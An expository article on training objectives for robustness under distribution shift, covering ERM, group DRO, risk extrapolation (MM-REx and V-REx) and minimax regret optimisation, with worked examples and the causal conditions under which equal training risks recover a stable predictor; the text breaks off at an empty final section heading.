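# Risk extrapolation and minimax regret: learning that holds up under distribution shift

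## What changes when a model meets data from a different distribution?

Risk extrapolation and minimax regret are two training objectives intended to produce machine-learning models that keep working under distribution shift, when the data in use differ statistically from the training data. Standard training does not ensure this. It optimizes a model to predict well on examples like those it was trained on, so the model may rely on patterns that hold only in such examples.

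The usual example is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial image tagger gave to photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the top labels were "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and in another seaside picture the tagger identified the animal only as "mammal". This suggests that the tagger relied on grass as a cue for recognizing cows.

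Three photographs can't establish that reading, and a drop in accuracy is generally weak evidence for it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, correctly identified a water ouzel (a bird of fast streams) from the surrounding water but mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal. Firmer evidence comes from the main experiment by Beery and colleagues, which used wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same ten and on pictures from nine new locations. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.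 The mix of species was similar in the two sets, so it probably does not account for the gap.

These models are old, but current ones still have the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes systems that report objects absent from an image, partly because those objects often appear with that kind of background in the training data.

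### Environments, risk and the pooled average

An *environment* is one source of data with its own distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$: one camera location, one hospital, one year. Papers also say "domain" or "group". The *risk* of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate, so the camera-trap classifier had a risk of about 0.19 at familiar locations and 0.41 at new ones.

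Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Standard training therefore uses the average loss on the examples at hand. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the examples from all training environments and picks the model with the lowest average loss. If $n_e$ of the $n$ examples come from environment $e$, and $\hat R_e(f)$ is the average loss on those, ERM minimises

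$$\hat R_{\text{ERM}}(f)=\sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) weights each source by how much data it supplied. Suppose the training set has 9,000 patients from one hospital and 1,000 from another. A model with error rates of 5% at the large hospital and 50% at the small one has a pooled error of 9.5%. A model with 10% error at both has a pooled error of 10%, so ERM selects the first model even though it is wrong for half the patients at the small hospital.

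Pooling also discards information about which patterns are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. In one training environment 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. Suppose that camels stand on sand in the same proportions and that the two environments are equally large. A model that uses the background rule, "green means cow", misclassifies 20% of the pictures in the first environment and 10% in the second. A model that uses only the animal's shape misclassifies 25% in both, because many of the animals are too far away to make out. ERM picks the background rule because its average error is 15%, against 25% for the shape rule. In a country where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the background rule misclassifies 90% of the pictures,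 while the shape rule still misclassifies 25%. The background rule's instability was already visible in training, where its error was 20% in one environment and 10% in the other, but pooling reduces these to a single average of 15%.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A joint distribution can change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, or in the relation between input and label, $P(Y\mid X)$. Under *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, even though the training set contained no images that look like it.

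Under *concept shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input needs a different answer. The textbook's examples are diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which doctors revise over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. More data from the old distribution doesn't help, because its labels are wrong for the new one.

Both kinds of shift can occur in one problem, as in the cow example. When a picture shows the animal clearly, the label doesn't depend on the background, so a change of scenery is only covariate shift. When the animal is a distant blur, the background helps predict the label, but the relation between them differs from country to country, which makes it concept shift. A *spurious feature* is an input feature, such as the green background, that predicts the label in training but has a different relation to it elsewhere.

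Which methods are useful depends partly on which kind of shift is most common, and that has to be measured. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. Changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most prevalent, although existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift. Five datasets is a small sample, but the finding is a reason to check whether $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed before trusting a method that assumes it is.

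### Why every method must state its uncertainty set

No training method can protect against every possible shift. Suppose two possible futures contain the same pictures of cats and dogs, but every label is swapped in the second. The training data may be identical in both cases. A classifier that errs on a share $r$ of the pictures in one future errs on $1-r$ in the other, so its worse error rate is at least one half, the rate expected from random guessing.

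Swapped labels are a rather artificial threat, but restricting the rules that could be true does not remove the obstacle. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that it remains even when the learner knows that the true labelling is one of just three rules, there is no noise, and the training set is as large as one likes. The proof starts from the fact that each rule answers yes or no, so at least two of the three agree on any given input. If there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules must agree on infinitely many of them. If the training set consists of a million inputs on which that pair agrees, the labels are the same whichever rule of the pair is true. The learner therefore returns the same model in both cases, and in one of them the model is wrong somewhere outside the training set.

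This theorem counts only exact recovery of the rule as success, which is a strict standard. Yang and colleagues also prove a version that allows a small error, and the obstacle remains. On their account, a guarantee requires an assumption about how the observed data relate to the unobserved data, and using a small class of models cannot replace that assumption.

Robust methods make that assumption explicit through an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$, the set of test distributions against which the method protects (some papers call it a perturbation set). *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) then minimises the largest risk over the set:

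$$\min_f\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\ R_P(f).$$

The result now depends on how we choose $\mathcal U$. A classical choice is a ball containing all distributions within some statistical distance of the training distribution. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside newer choices. A ball needs only one source of data, but it also includes distributions that no one will ever encounter, and a model that guards against those can end up too pessimistic to be useful. Data from several environments allow a less arbitrary choice.

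### Group DRO and the worst mixture

*Group DRO* uses all mixtures of the training environments as its uncertainty set. A mixture draws each example from environment $e$ with probability $\lambda_e$, where the weights $\lambda_e$ are non-negative and sum to one. For the hospitals, this protects against any change in the share of patients from each, provided that the mix of patients within each hospital stays the same.

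There are infinitely many mixtures, but group DRO never has to search through them. The risk on a mixture is the weighted sum of the risks in its parts, $\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)$. Suppose a model has risks of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 in three environments. With weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the mixture has risk

$$0.2\times 0.10+0.3\times 0.25+0.5\times 0.40=0.295.$$

Shifting 0.1 of weight from the first environment to the third raises this by $0.1\times(0.40-0.10)=0.03$. Any weight outside the third environment can move there with a gain, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the third and has risk 0.40. In general,

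$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge 0,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)=\max_e R_e(f),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Where several environments tie for the largest risk, mixtures of them are equally bad, but none is worse than a single one. Group DRO thus amounts to minimising the risk in the worst training environment. Which environment that is depends on the model, and it can change in the course of training.

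Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting bird photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The four combinations of bird and background are the environments. An image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination.

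Changing the objective was not enough to fix this reliably. A large network can fit every training example, and once its training loss is near zero in all four groups, it nearly minimizes both the average loss and the maximum group loss. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The objective made a large difference only after the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty, and their average accuracies were within a point of each other. Any objective built from training risks can have the same problem, because it can act only on differences that remain in those risks.

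### Two departures from group DRO

Group DRO multiplies each risk $R_e$ by a weight $\lambda_e$. Risk extrapolation changes the weights, and minimax regret replaces the risks with regrets.

The trouble with the weights is that mixtures only interpolate. Return to the cows and camels, where the background rule has risks of 0.20 and 0.10. No mixture of the two training environments gives it a risk above 0.20, so group DRO prefers it to the shape rule at 0.25, just as ERM does, and the country where it errs on 90% of the pictures lies outside the uncertainty set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) enlarges the set by allowing some weights to be negative, as long as they still sum to one. Weights of 8 and −7 describe the new country exactly: the share of cows on grass is $8\times 0.8-7\times 0.9=0.1$, and the risk of the background rule is

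$$8\times 0.20-7\times 0.10=0.90.$$

The shape rule has the same risk in both environments, so the same weights leave it at 0.25. Risk extrapolation assumes that shifts at test time resemble the differences among the training environments in kind, though they may be much larger. It has two forms. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) takes the worst case over the enlarged set of weights, and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises the variance of the training risks.

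The trouble with the risks is that a high one can have two causes. The model may be poor, or the environment may be hard for any model. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, describe the second case in medicine, where patients who have undergone fewer or less informative tests are harder to diagnose however good the model is, and group DRO may give them extra weight to no purpose. *Regret*, also called excess risk, separates the two causes by subtracting the lowest risk attainable:

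$$\text{Regret}_P(f)=R_P(f)-\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_P(f').$$

The set $\mathcal F$ is the *comparator class*, the models against which regret is measured. Typically it is the class from which training also selects,

$$\mathcal F=\{f_\theta:\theta\in\Theta\},$$

for example all settings $\theta$ of the weights in one neural-network architecture. Regret is then never negative, and it is zero when no model in the class does better on $P$. It is always relative to the class: a richer $\mathcal F$ may contain a better model for $P$, which raises the regret of $f$ although $f$ has not changed.

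Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, put regret in the place of risk in the DRO objective. *Minimax regret optimisation* (MRO) solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \text{Regret}_P(f).$$

Suppose the best models for the three environments reach risks of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.38. The earlier model, with risks of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, then has regrets of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Group DRO would work only on lowering the risk in the third environment, where it can fall by at most 0.02, while MRO would work on the first, where the regret is largest.

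Arjovsky and colleagues had already used a baseline for each environment, writing robust training as minimising the largest value of $R_e(f)-r_e$, where $r_e$ is a constant for training environment $e$. Setting every $r_e$ to zero gives group DRO, and setting each to the lowest attainable risk in its environment gives the largest regret over the training environments. Under ERM these constants would make no difference, because they lower every model's average by the same amount. Under a maximum they can change which environment is worst, and therefore which model training selects.

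## How does risk extrapolation turn training risks into an objective?

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021), the conference version of the 2020 paper, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues aim for low risks in the training environments and similar risks across them. These aims can conflict. If a model improves only in the environment where it already does best, its average risk falls but its risks move further apart. MM-REx and V-REx are two ways of trading off these aims. The paper's proofs use a stricter rule, which selects the lowest-risk model among those whose training risks are exactly equal across environments.

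### Minimax risk extrapolation

With $m$ training environments, MM-REx minimises

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\max_{\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min},\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_e R_e(f).$$

The only change from group DRO is the lower bound $\lambda_{\min}$ on the weights, which may now be negative.

As in group DRO, finding the worst weights takes no search. Call the largest training risk $R_{\max}$ and write every risk as $R_{\max}-d_e$, where $d_e\ge 0$ is the amount by which environment $e$ falls short of the worst. Because the weights sum to one,

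$$\sum_e\lambda_e R_e=R_{\max}-\sum_e\lambda_e d_e.$$

To make this as large as possible, give every environment except the worst the smallest weight allowed, $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst environment takes the remaining weight, $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$. Substituting these weights and collecting terms gives the closed form

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f).$$

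At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ only the maximum is left, which is group DRO. At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ every weight has to equal $1/m$, so the objective is the plain average of the risks, and that is ERM if the environments supply equal amounts of data. For negative values it helps to rearrange the formula:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=R_{\max}+|\lambda_{\min}|\sum_e\big(R_{\max}-R_e(f)\big).$$

A model's score is its worst training risk plus a penalty for each environment where its risk is lower. If the largest gap between two training risks is $\epsilon > 0$, the score is at least $R_{\max}+|\lambda_{\min}|\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $\lambda_{\min}\to-\infty$. If the risks are all equal, there is no penalty and the score equals that shared risk for every $\lambda_{\min}$, so only models with equal risks have a finite score in the limit.

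Suppose model A has risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three environments, and model B has a risk of 0.35 in all three. ERM chooses A, with an average of 0.2 against 0.35, and so does group DRO, with a maximum of 0.3 against 0.35. Indeed A is better in every single environment. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, however, the worst weights for A are −1, −1 and 3, and its score is

$$-0.1-0.2+3\times 0.3=0.6.$$

B still scores 0.35, so MM-REx chooses B. A's score is $0.3+0.3\,|\lambda_{\min}|$ in general, so the choice flips once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −1/6.

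Whether B is the better choice depends on the environments that come next. Suppose the three environments are successive years. If A's risk keeps rising by 0.1 a year, it reaches 0.4 in the fourth year, and B has the lower risk from then on. If later years resemble the first three, B's risk will be 0.05 to 0.25 higher than A's every year.

The example also assumes that a model like B is available. Without one, MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ would select random guessing over A, even though A is right at least 70% of the time in every training environment. For a label with two values, random guessing has an error rate of 0.5 everywhere, so its score is 0.5, lower than A's 0.6.

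### The variance penalty

V-REx keeps the sum of the risks and adds a penalty on their variance:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f)=\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

At $\beta=0$ this is ERM, again for environments of equal size. If a model's risks differ, their variance is positive, so its score grows without limit as $\beta\to\infty$, just as under MM-REx.

The variance is also a measure of how far the risks differ pair by pair. Expanding $(R_i-R_j)^2$ and averaging over all pairs gives twice the mean of the squared risks minus twice the square of their mean. That is twice the variance, so

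$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)=\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m(R_i-R_j)^2.$$

Model A's risks have a variance of $0.02/3\approx 0.0067$, and B's have none. The sums of their risks are 0.6 and 1.05, so V-REx switches to B when the penalty on A exceeds the difference of 0.45, which requires $\beta$ above $0.45/(0.02/3)=67.5$. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes V-REx with the mean of the risks instead of the sum, which lowers the threshold to 22.5. A penalty weight copied from one paper to another therefore has the same effect only if both use the same form.

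With two environments, the two objectives are close relatives. Doubling the MM-REx score, which does not change which model wins, gives

$$R_1+R_2+(1-2\lambda_{\min})\,|R_1-R_2|,$$

while V-REx is

$$R_1+R_2+\tfrac{\beta}{4}(R_1-R_2)^2.$$

With two training environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between their risks, and V-REx penalises the square of that difference. With three or more, the two methods are less alike, because MM-REx gives every environment except the worst the same weight, however much their risks differ.

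*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the framework of risk extrapolation. This seems right, since V-REx shares a limit with MM-REx but is not derived from it. The gap is fairly small, though, because V-REx penalizes the variance of the risks, and a penalty on their *standard deviation* would correspond to a worst case. Suppose the weights on the risks can be anywhere in a ball around $1/m$, with negative values allowed and the sum still fixed at one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst weighted sum in that ball is the mean risk plus a constant times the standard deviation. MM-REx also takes a worst case over weights, but its set of weights has corners.

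### The risk plane

Equal training risks can be informative about an unseen environment because a model's risk is a sum (or integral) of the losses on individual examples, each multiplied by its probability. The rule for mixtures, that risks combine with the same weights as the distributions, therefore also holds for negative weights.

In the cows and camels example, let $s$ be the share of cows on grass, which is also the share of camels on sand. The background rule's risk is $1-s$, so its risks in both training environments and in the country where cows rarely stand on grass fall on one straight line. The shape rule's line is flat because its risk is 0.25 for every $s$. When environments differ in two respects, the line becomes a plane, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes its penalties as flattening this "risk plane". On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten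 digits with color as the spurious feature, a straight line through the training risks accurately predicted the risks in test environments where the link between color and label was weaker or reversed.

If all training risks equal $r$, any weighted sum with weights adding to one also equals $r$, so the model has the same risk at every point of the plane, no matter how far from the training environments. This guarantee does not extend beyond the plane. If snow appears in none of the training environments, a snowy country is not a weighted sum of them, and the training risks do not determine how well the model performs there.

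This picture also explains how a *higher* risk in an easy environment can help. Suppose a model follows the background rule on a random fraction $w$ of pictures and the shape rule on the rest. Its training risks are

$$0.25-0.05\,w\ \text{ at } s=0.8,\qquad 0.25-0.15\,w\ \text{ at } s=0.9.$$

Relying less on the background raises both risks, but three times as fast in the easier environment. The two risks are equal only at $w=0$, where the model ignores the background. Group DRO minimizes only the risk in the harder environment, so it sets $w=1$. The MM-REx score is $0.25-w\,(0.05+0.1\lambda_{\min})$, so the best choice is $w=0$ once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −1/2. At $\lambda_{\min}=-1/2$, the worst weights correspond to a country with $s=0.75$, the value at which the background rule stops being better than the shape rule.

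Both objectives depend only on the risks, so they cannot distinguish a model that has stopped using a spurious feature from one that has simply become worse. If model A's risks go from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3 in all three environments, its MM-REx score improves from 0.6 to 0.3, although its risk has not fallen in any environment. The higher risks are worthwhile only if A's low risks came from something that will change. An environment can also be easy because its labels contain less noise, and then raising the risk there has no benefit.

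### Negative probabilities

Some weighted sums of distributions are not distributions. Weights of 9 and −8 on the two training environments describe a country where no cow stands on grass, since $9\times 0.8-8\times 0.9=0$. Weights of 12 and −11 put the share of cows on grass at −30%. They also give the background rule an error rate of

$$12\times 0.20-11\times 0.10=1.3,$$

or 130%. The probabilities still sum to one, but no population matches them.

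*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* interprets a negative probability in the weighted sum as a positive probability multiplied by the negated loss. When the loss counts errors on a two-valued label, a prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. Negating the loss on a picture labeled "cow" therefore gives the loss on the same picture labeled "camel", minus a constant that is the same for every model. So a negative weight on pictures of cows on grass acts like a positive weight on the same pictures with the label flipped. In effect, the uncertainty set includes changes in the relation between input and label as well as changes in scenery.

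In MM-REx, a model cannot drive its score towards minus infinity by doing terribly on the negatively weighted examples, even when the loss has no upper bound, as with squared error. Equal weights of $1/m$ are always allowed, so the maximum can never be lower than the average risk. In V-REx, the variance grows with the square of the gap between risks and outweighs whatever the model gains by widening it.

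A harder problem is that one number, $\lambda_{\min}$, sets how far the uncertainty set extends in every direction. The paper illustrates the set with two binary features and four training environments. The first feature has probability 0.4 or 0.6, the second has probability 0.1 or 0.9, and all four combinations occur. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=-1/2$ sensibly widens the range of the first probability to 0.2–0.8, but it widens the range of the second to −0.7–1.7, most of which is impossible. The set contains the most impossible cases for the features that already vary most in training, and a smaller $|\lambda_{\min}|$ would fix this only by reducing protection against shifts in the first feature.

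Negative weights can also make the weighted sum of training risks non-convex, even if each risk is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck). Convergence results for group DRO still apply when the sum is convex, but the paper does not establish when that is or how negative weights affect the solutions that training finds.

### Costly and cheap inputs

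So far the differences between environments have concerned a spurious feature. Equal risks can also protect against pure covariate shift, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows with a model that must name the type of each input. A share $q$ of the inputs is "costly" and the rest is "cheap". Calling a costly input cheap incurs a loss of 4, calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss of 2, and a right answer incurs none. The model is too limited to tell the inputs apart, so all it can choose is the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". (The paper's text describes $p$ as the probability of answering "costly", but its formula requires this reading.) The risk is

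$$R_q(p)=2(1-p)(1-q)+4pq.$$

Take two training environments with $q=0.5$ and $q=0.7$. Their risks are $1+p$ and $0.6+2.2p$. Both rise with $p$, so ERM and group DRO each set $p=0$ and always answer "costly". That gives training risks of 1.0 and 0.6, but a risk of 2 in an environment where every input is cheap. The two training risks are equal only at $p=1/3$, and there

$$R_q(1/3)=\tfrac43(1-q)+\tfrac43 q=\tfrac43$$

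for every $q$. No other $p$ has a lower worst case over all possible shares. Any two training environments with different shares lead to the same answer, whereas the choices of ERM and group DRO depend on which shares happen to be in the training data.

Equalising the risks protects against a change in the mix, but it gives a higher risk if the mix stays the same. At $q=0.6$ the equalised model has a risk of 1.33, compared with 0.8 for the "always costly" model, and it has the lower risk only when fewer than a third of the inputs are costly. The example also assumes that the model can't recognize both types. A model that could would have zero risk in every environment, so the shift would do no harm.

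Another example in the paper combines both kinds of shift, using inputs of 0, 1 or 2 and a binary label. Some environments disagree about the label for input 2, while others differ in how often 0 and 1 occur. Risk extrapolation leads the model to predict 50% for input 2 and to divide its capacity equally between inputs 0 and 1. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It would also lead the model to predict 50% for input 2, but to divide its capacity according to how common each input was in training. The paper doesn't fully derive this comparison, but the example shows why Krueger and colleagues expected risk extrapolation to do better than IRM under covariate shift.

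### Why V-REx is easier to optimise

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that lower the objective. What matters then is how strongly each environment's risk counts in a step. Under V-REx, the risk in environment $e$ has the coefficient

$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean training risk. For model A at $\beta=67.5$, the coefficients are −3.5, 1 and 5.5. Training works hard on the worst environment and deliberately raises the loss in the best one. A coefficient turns negative only when a risk lies more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean, which here is 0.022.

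*Understanding Domain Generalization* suggests that this reversal may help by undoing memorisation. When a network memorises examples from one environment, it lowers the risk only in that environment, and the negative coefficient may then push it to unlearn them. This hypothesis requires the network to memorise some environments more than others.

The difference between V-REx and MM-REx is clear when the risks are nearly equal, for example 0.299, 0.300 and 0.301. The V-REx coefficients are 0.955, 1 and 1.045, so a step is almost the same as in ordinary training and lowers all three risks together. The MM-REx coefficients are still −1, −1 and 3. One step may make another environment the worst, which moves the weight of 3 to it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that MM-REx typically entered a phase in which the worst environment changed rapidly between steps,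 though the average risk could still fall gradually. The paper found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suggests that its smoother gradients may be a reason.

Because V-REx is smooth, it never makes the risks exactly equal in the example with costly and cheap inputs. MM-REx does, at $p=1/3$, once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −5/6. V-REx leaves $p$ at zero until $\beta$ exceeds 13.3, then chooses $p=1/3-4.44/\beta$, which approaches 1/3 as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=100$ it answers "cheap" with probability 0.289, and its worst risk over all possible shares is 1.42, compared with 1.33 when the risks are exactly equal.

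## When does equalising risks find the stable predictor, and when does it fail?

A model with equal training risks has not necessarily learned anything stable, since random guessing also produces equal risks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that, for certain training environments, the best model with equal risks predicts the label only from its causes. The same paper also gives a small example in which equalising risks leads to the opposite choice.

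### Causes and interventions

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations. For example, $do(X_j=x)$ sets the variable $X_j$ to a fixed value $x$, so it no longer depends on its causes. If a hospital gives every patient the same dose of a drug, the dose no longer depends on how ill the patient is, but recovery depends on the dose in the same way as before.

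Each environment is then the same causal model under its own interventions. The equation for the label $Y$ is the *mechanism* of $Y$. As long as no environment changes this mechanism, a predictor that has learned it gives the right answer however the inputs change. A predictor that relies on effects of $Y$ can fail, because an intervention can change how those effects depend on $Y$.

### Why three interventions rule out a wrong coefficient

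The paper's Theorem 1 is about linear models. The label follows

$$Y=\sum_i\gamma_iX_i+\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is zero for every input that is not a direct cause. The predictor is $\hat Y=\sum_i\beta_iX_i$, and the loss is squared error. Suppose that the environments include three different interventions $do(X_i=x)$ on every input, and that the predictor has the lowest risk among those with exactly equal risks. Then $\beta_i=\gamma_i$ for every input.

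The proof is by contradiction. Write $\alpha_i=\gamma_i-\beta_i$ for the error in each coefficient and suppose that some of these errors are not zero. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, pick one, $X_j$, that does not influence any of the others. Fixing $X_j$ at $x$ then changes only one term in the residual $Y-\hat Y$, which becomes $\alpha_jx+S$, where $S$ collects the noise $\varepsilon$ and the errors from the other inputs. The risk is

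$$\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\mathbb{E}[S]\,x+\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

Setting this equal to any fixed risk gives a quadratic equation in $x$, which has at most two roots, so three different values of $x$ cannot all produce the same risk. Hence $\alpha_j$ must be zero. The correct coefficients do produce equal risks, because they leave only $\varepsilon$ in the residual, and interventions on the inputs don't affect $\varepsilon$.

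For example, let $Y=2X+\varepsilon$, with noise of variance 1, and take the wrong predictor $3X$. Its risk under $do(X=x)$ is $x^2+1$. The risk is 2 at both $x=-1$ and $x=1$, so those two interventions give equal risks even though the predictor is wrong. Adding a third intervention at $x=2$ makes the risks unequal, because the risk there is 5.

With ten inputs, the theorem requires thirty environments, each of which holds one input at a chosen value. An experimenter might arrange that, but data from different hospitals or calendar years won't meet this requirement.

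Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity and allows any predictor that outputs probabilities, but it needs an environment for each of the infinitely many possible interventions on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Suppose a predictor $g$ differs from the mechanism of $Y$ at some input $x$. In the environment $do(X=x)$, every example has that input, so $g$ has a higher risk there than the mechanism does. If $g$ has equal risks across environments, its risk is higher in all of them, so the mechanism is the better predictor. The paper presents this theorem only to give insight into how equal risks relate to causes. It adds that ERM would not generally find the mechanism even with all these environments, because the predictor ERM selects depends on how much data comes from each.

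### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require that the inputs include all direct causes of $Y$ and that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. The second condition also rules out changes in the amount of label noise. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explicitly assumes that the function that produces $Y$ and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment.

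The third assumption is *homoskedasticity*, which here means that the lowest attainable loss is the same for every input. Without it, the stable predictor can have different risks in different environments. Suppose even this predictor errs on 10% of one kind of patient and 30% of another. Its error rate is 20% in a hospital that sees both kinds equally often and 12% in one where the first kind makes up 90% of patients. Requiring exactly equal risks would reject this predictor, even though the disease is the same in both hospitals.

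### Noise in the effect and noise in the label

A model with one cause and one effect shows what happens when the noise varies:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=wX_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=vY+N_2.$$

The noise terms have mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and neither $w$ nor $v$ is zero. For a predictor $\hat Y=\alpha X_1+\beta X_2$, substituting the equations into $\hat Y-Y$ and squaring gives the risk

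$$R=(\alpha-w+wv\beta)^2\sigma_1^2+(v\beta-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta^2\sigma_2^2.$$

If only $\sigma_2^2$ differs between environments, the risks can be equal only when $\beta=0$. With $\beta=0$, the risk is lowest at $\alpha=w$, so the rule finds the causal predictor.

If only $\sigma_Y^2$ differs, the risks are equal only when $\beta=1/v$. The first term is then $\alpha^2\sigma_1^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha=0$. This gives the *anti-causal* predictor $\hat Y=X_2/v$, which uses only the effect of $Y$ and not its cause. Label noise does not affect its risk because that noise passes in full into $X_2$. But the risk equals $\sigma_2^2/v^2$, so it rises in any new environment where $X_2$ is a noisier effect of $Y$.

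If only $\sigma_1^2$ differs, the condition for equal risks weakens to $\alpha=w(1-v\beta)$, and the best pair that satisfies it is the ordinary regression of $Y$ on both inputs. This is pure covariate shift, and nothing in the training data indicates that $X_2$ might be unreliable.

Several variances can also change at once. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), equal risks give the causal predictor when $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ change, and the anti-causal predictor when $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_Y$ change. With two environments, this holds if both variances rise together, but if one rises while the other falls, their contributions to the risk can cancel. For instance, when $w=v=1$ and $\alpha=1$, raising $\sigma_1^2$ by 1 and lowering $\sigma_2^2$ by 1 leaves the risk unchanged for any $\beta$.

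Other methods share V-REx's sensitivity to label noise. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes minimising a high quantile of the risk across environments, and proves that this recovers the causal predictor as the quantile approaches the worst case. But as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out, every method that seeks the causal predictor by equalising risks must assume that label noise is the same in every environment.

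*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested both cases on simulated data from Arjovsky and colleagues, with ten causes, ten effects and three environments of 1,000 examples each. The standard deviation of the varying noise was 0.2, 2 or 5. The two papers use "homoskedastic" and "heteroskedastic" for opposite cases, and the table follows the risk extrapolation paper because its labels fit its results. The figures are mean squared errors in the estimated weights when the model sees every variable directly.

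| Method | Effect noise varies: weights on causes | Effect noise varies: weights on effects | Label noise varies: weights on causes | Label noise varies: weights on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 19.2 |
| Risk extrapolation with baseline $\mathrm{Var}(Y_e)$ | 0.82 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

When the effect noise varied, risk extrapolation was nearly as accurate as IRM, and it stayed accurate when a hidden variable influenced the causes, label and effects. When the label noise varied, risk extrapolation put large weights on the effects. The results were similar when a rotation mixed the inputs. In that setting, with varying label noise, the errors were 7.8 for risk extrapolation and 0.04 for IRM.

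### Why subtracting the variance of the label did not help

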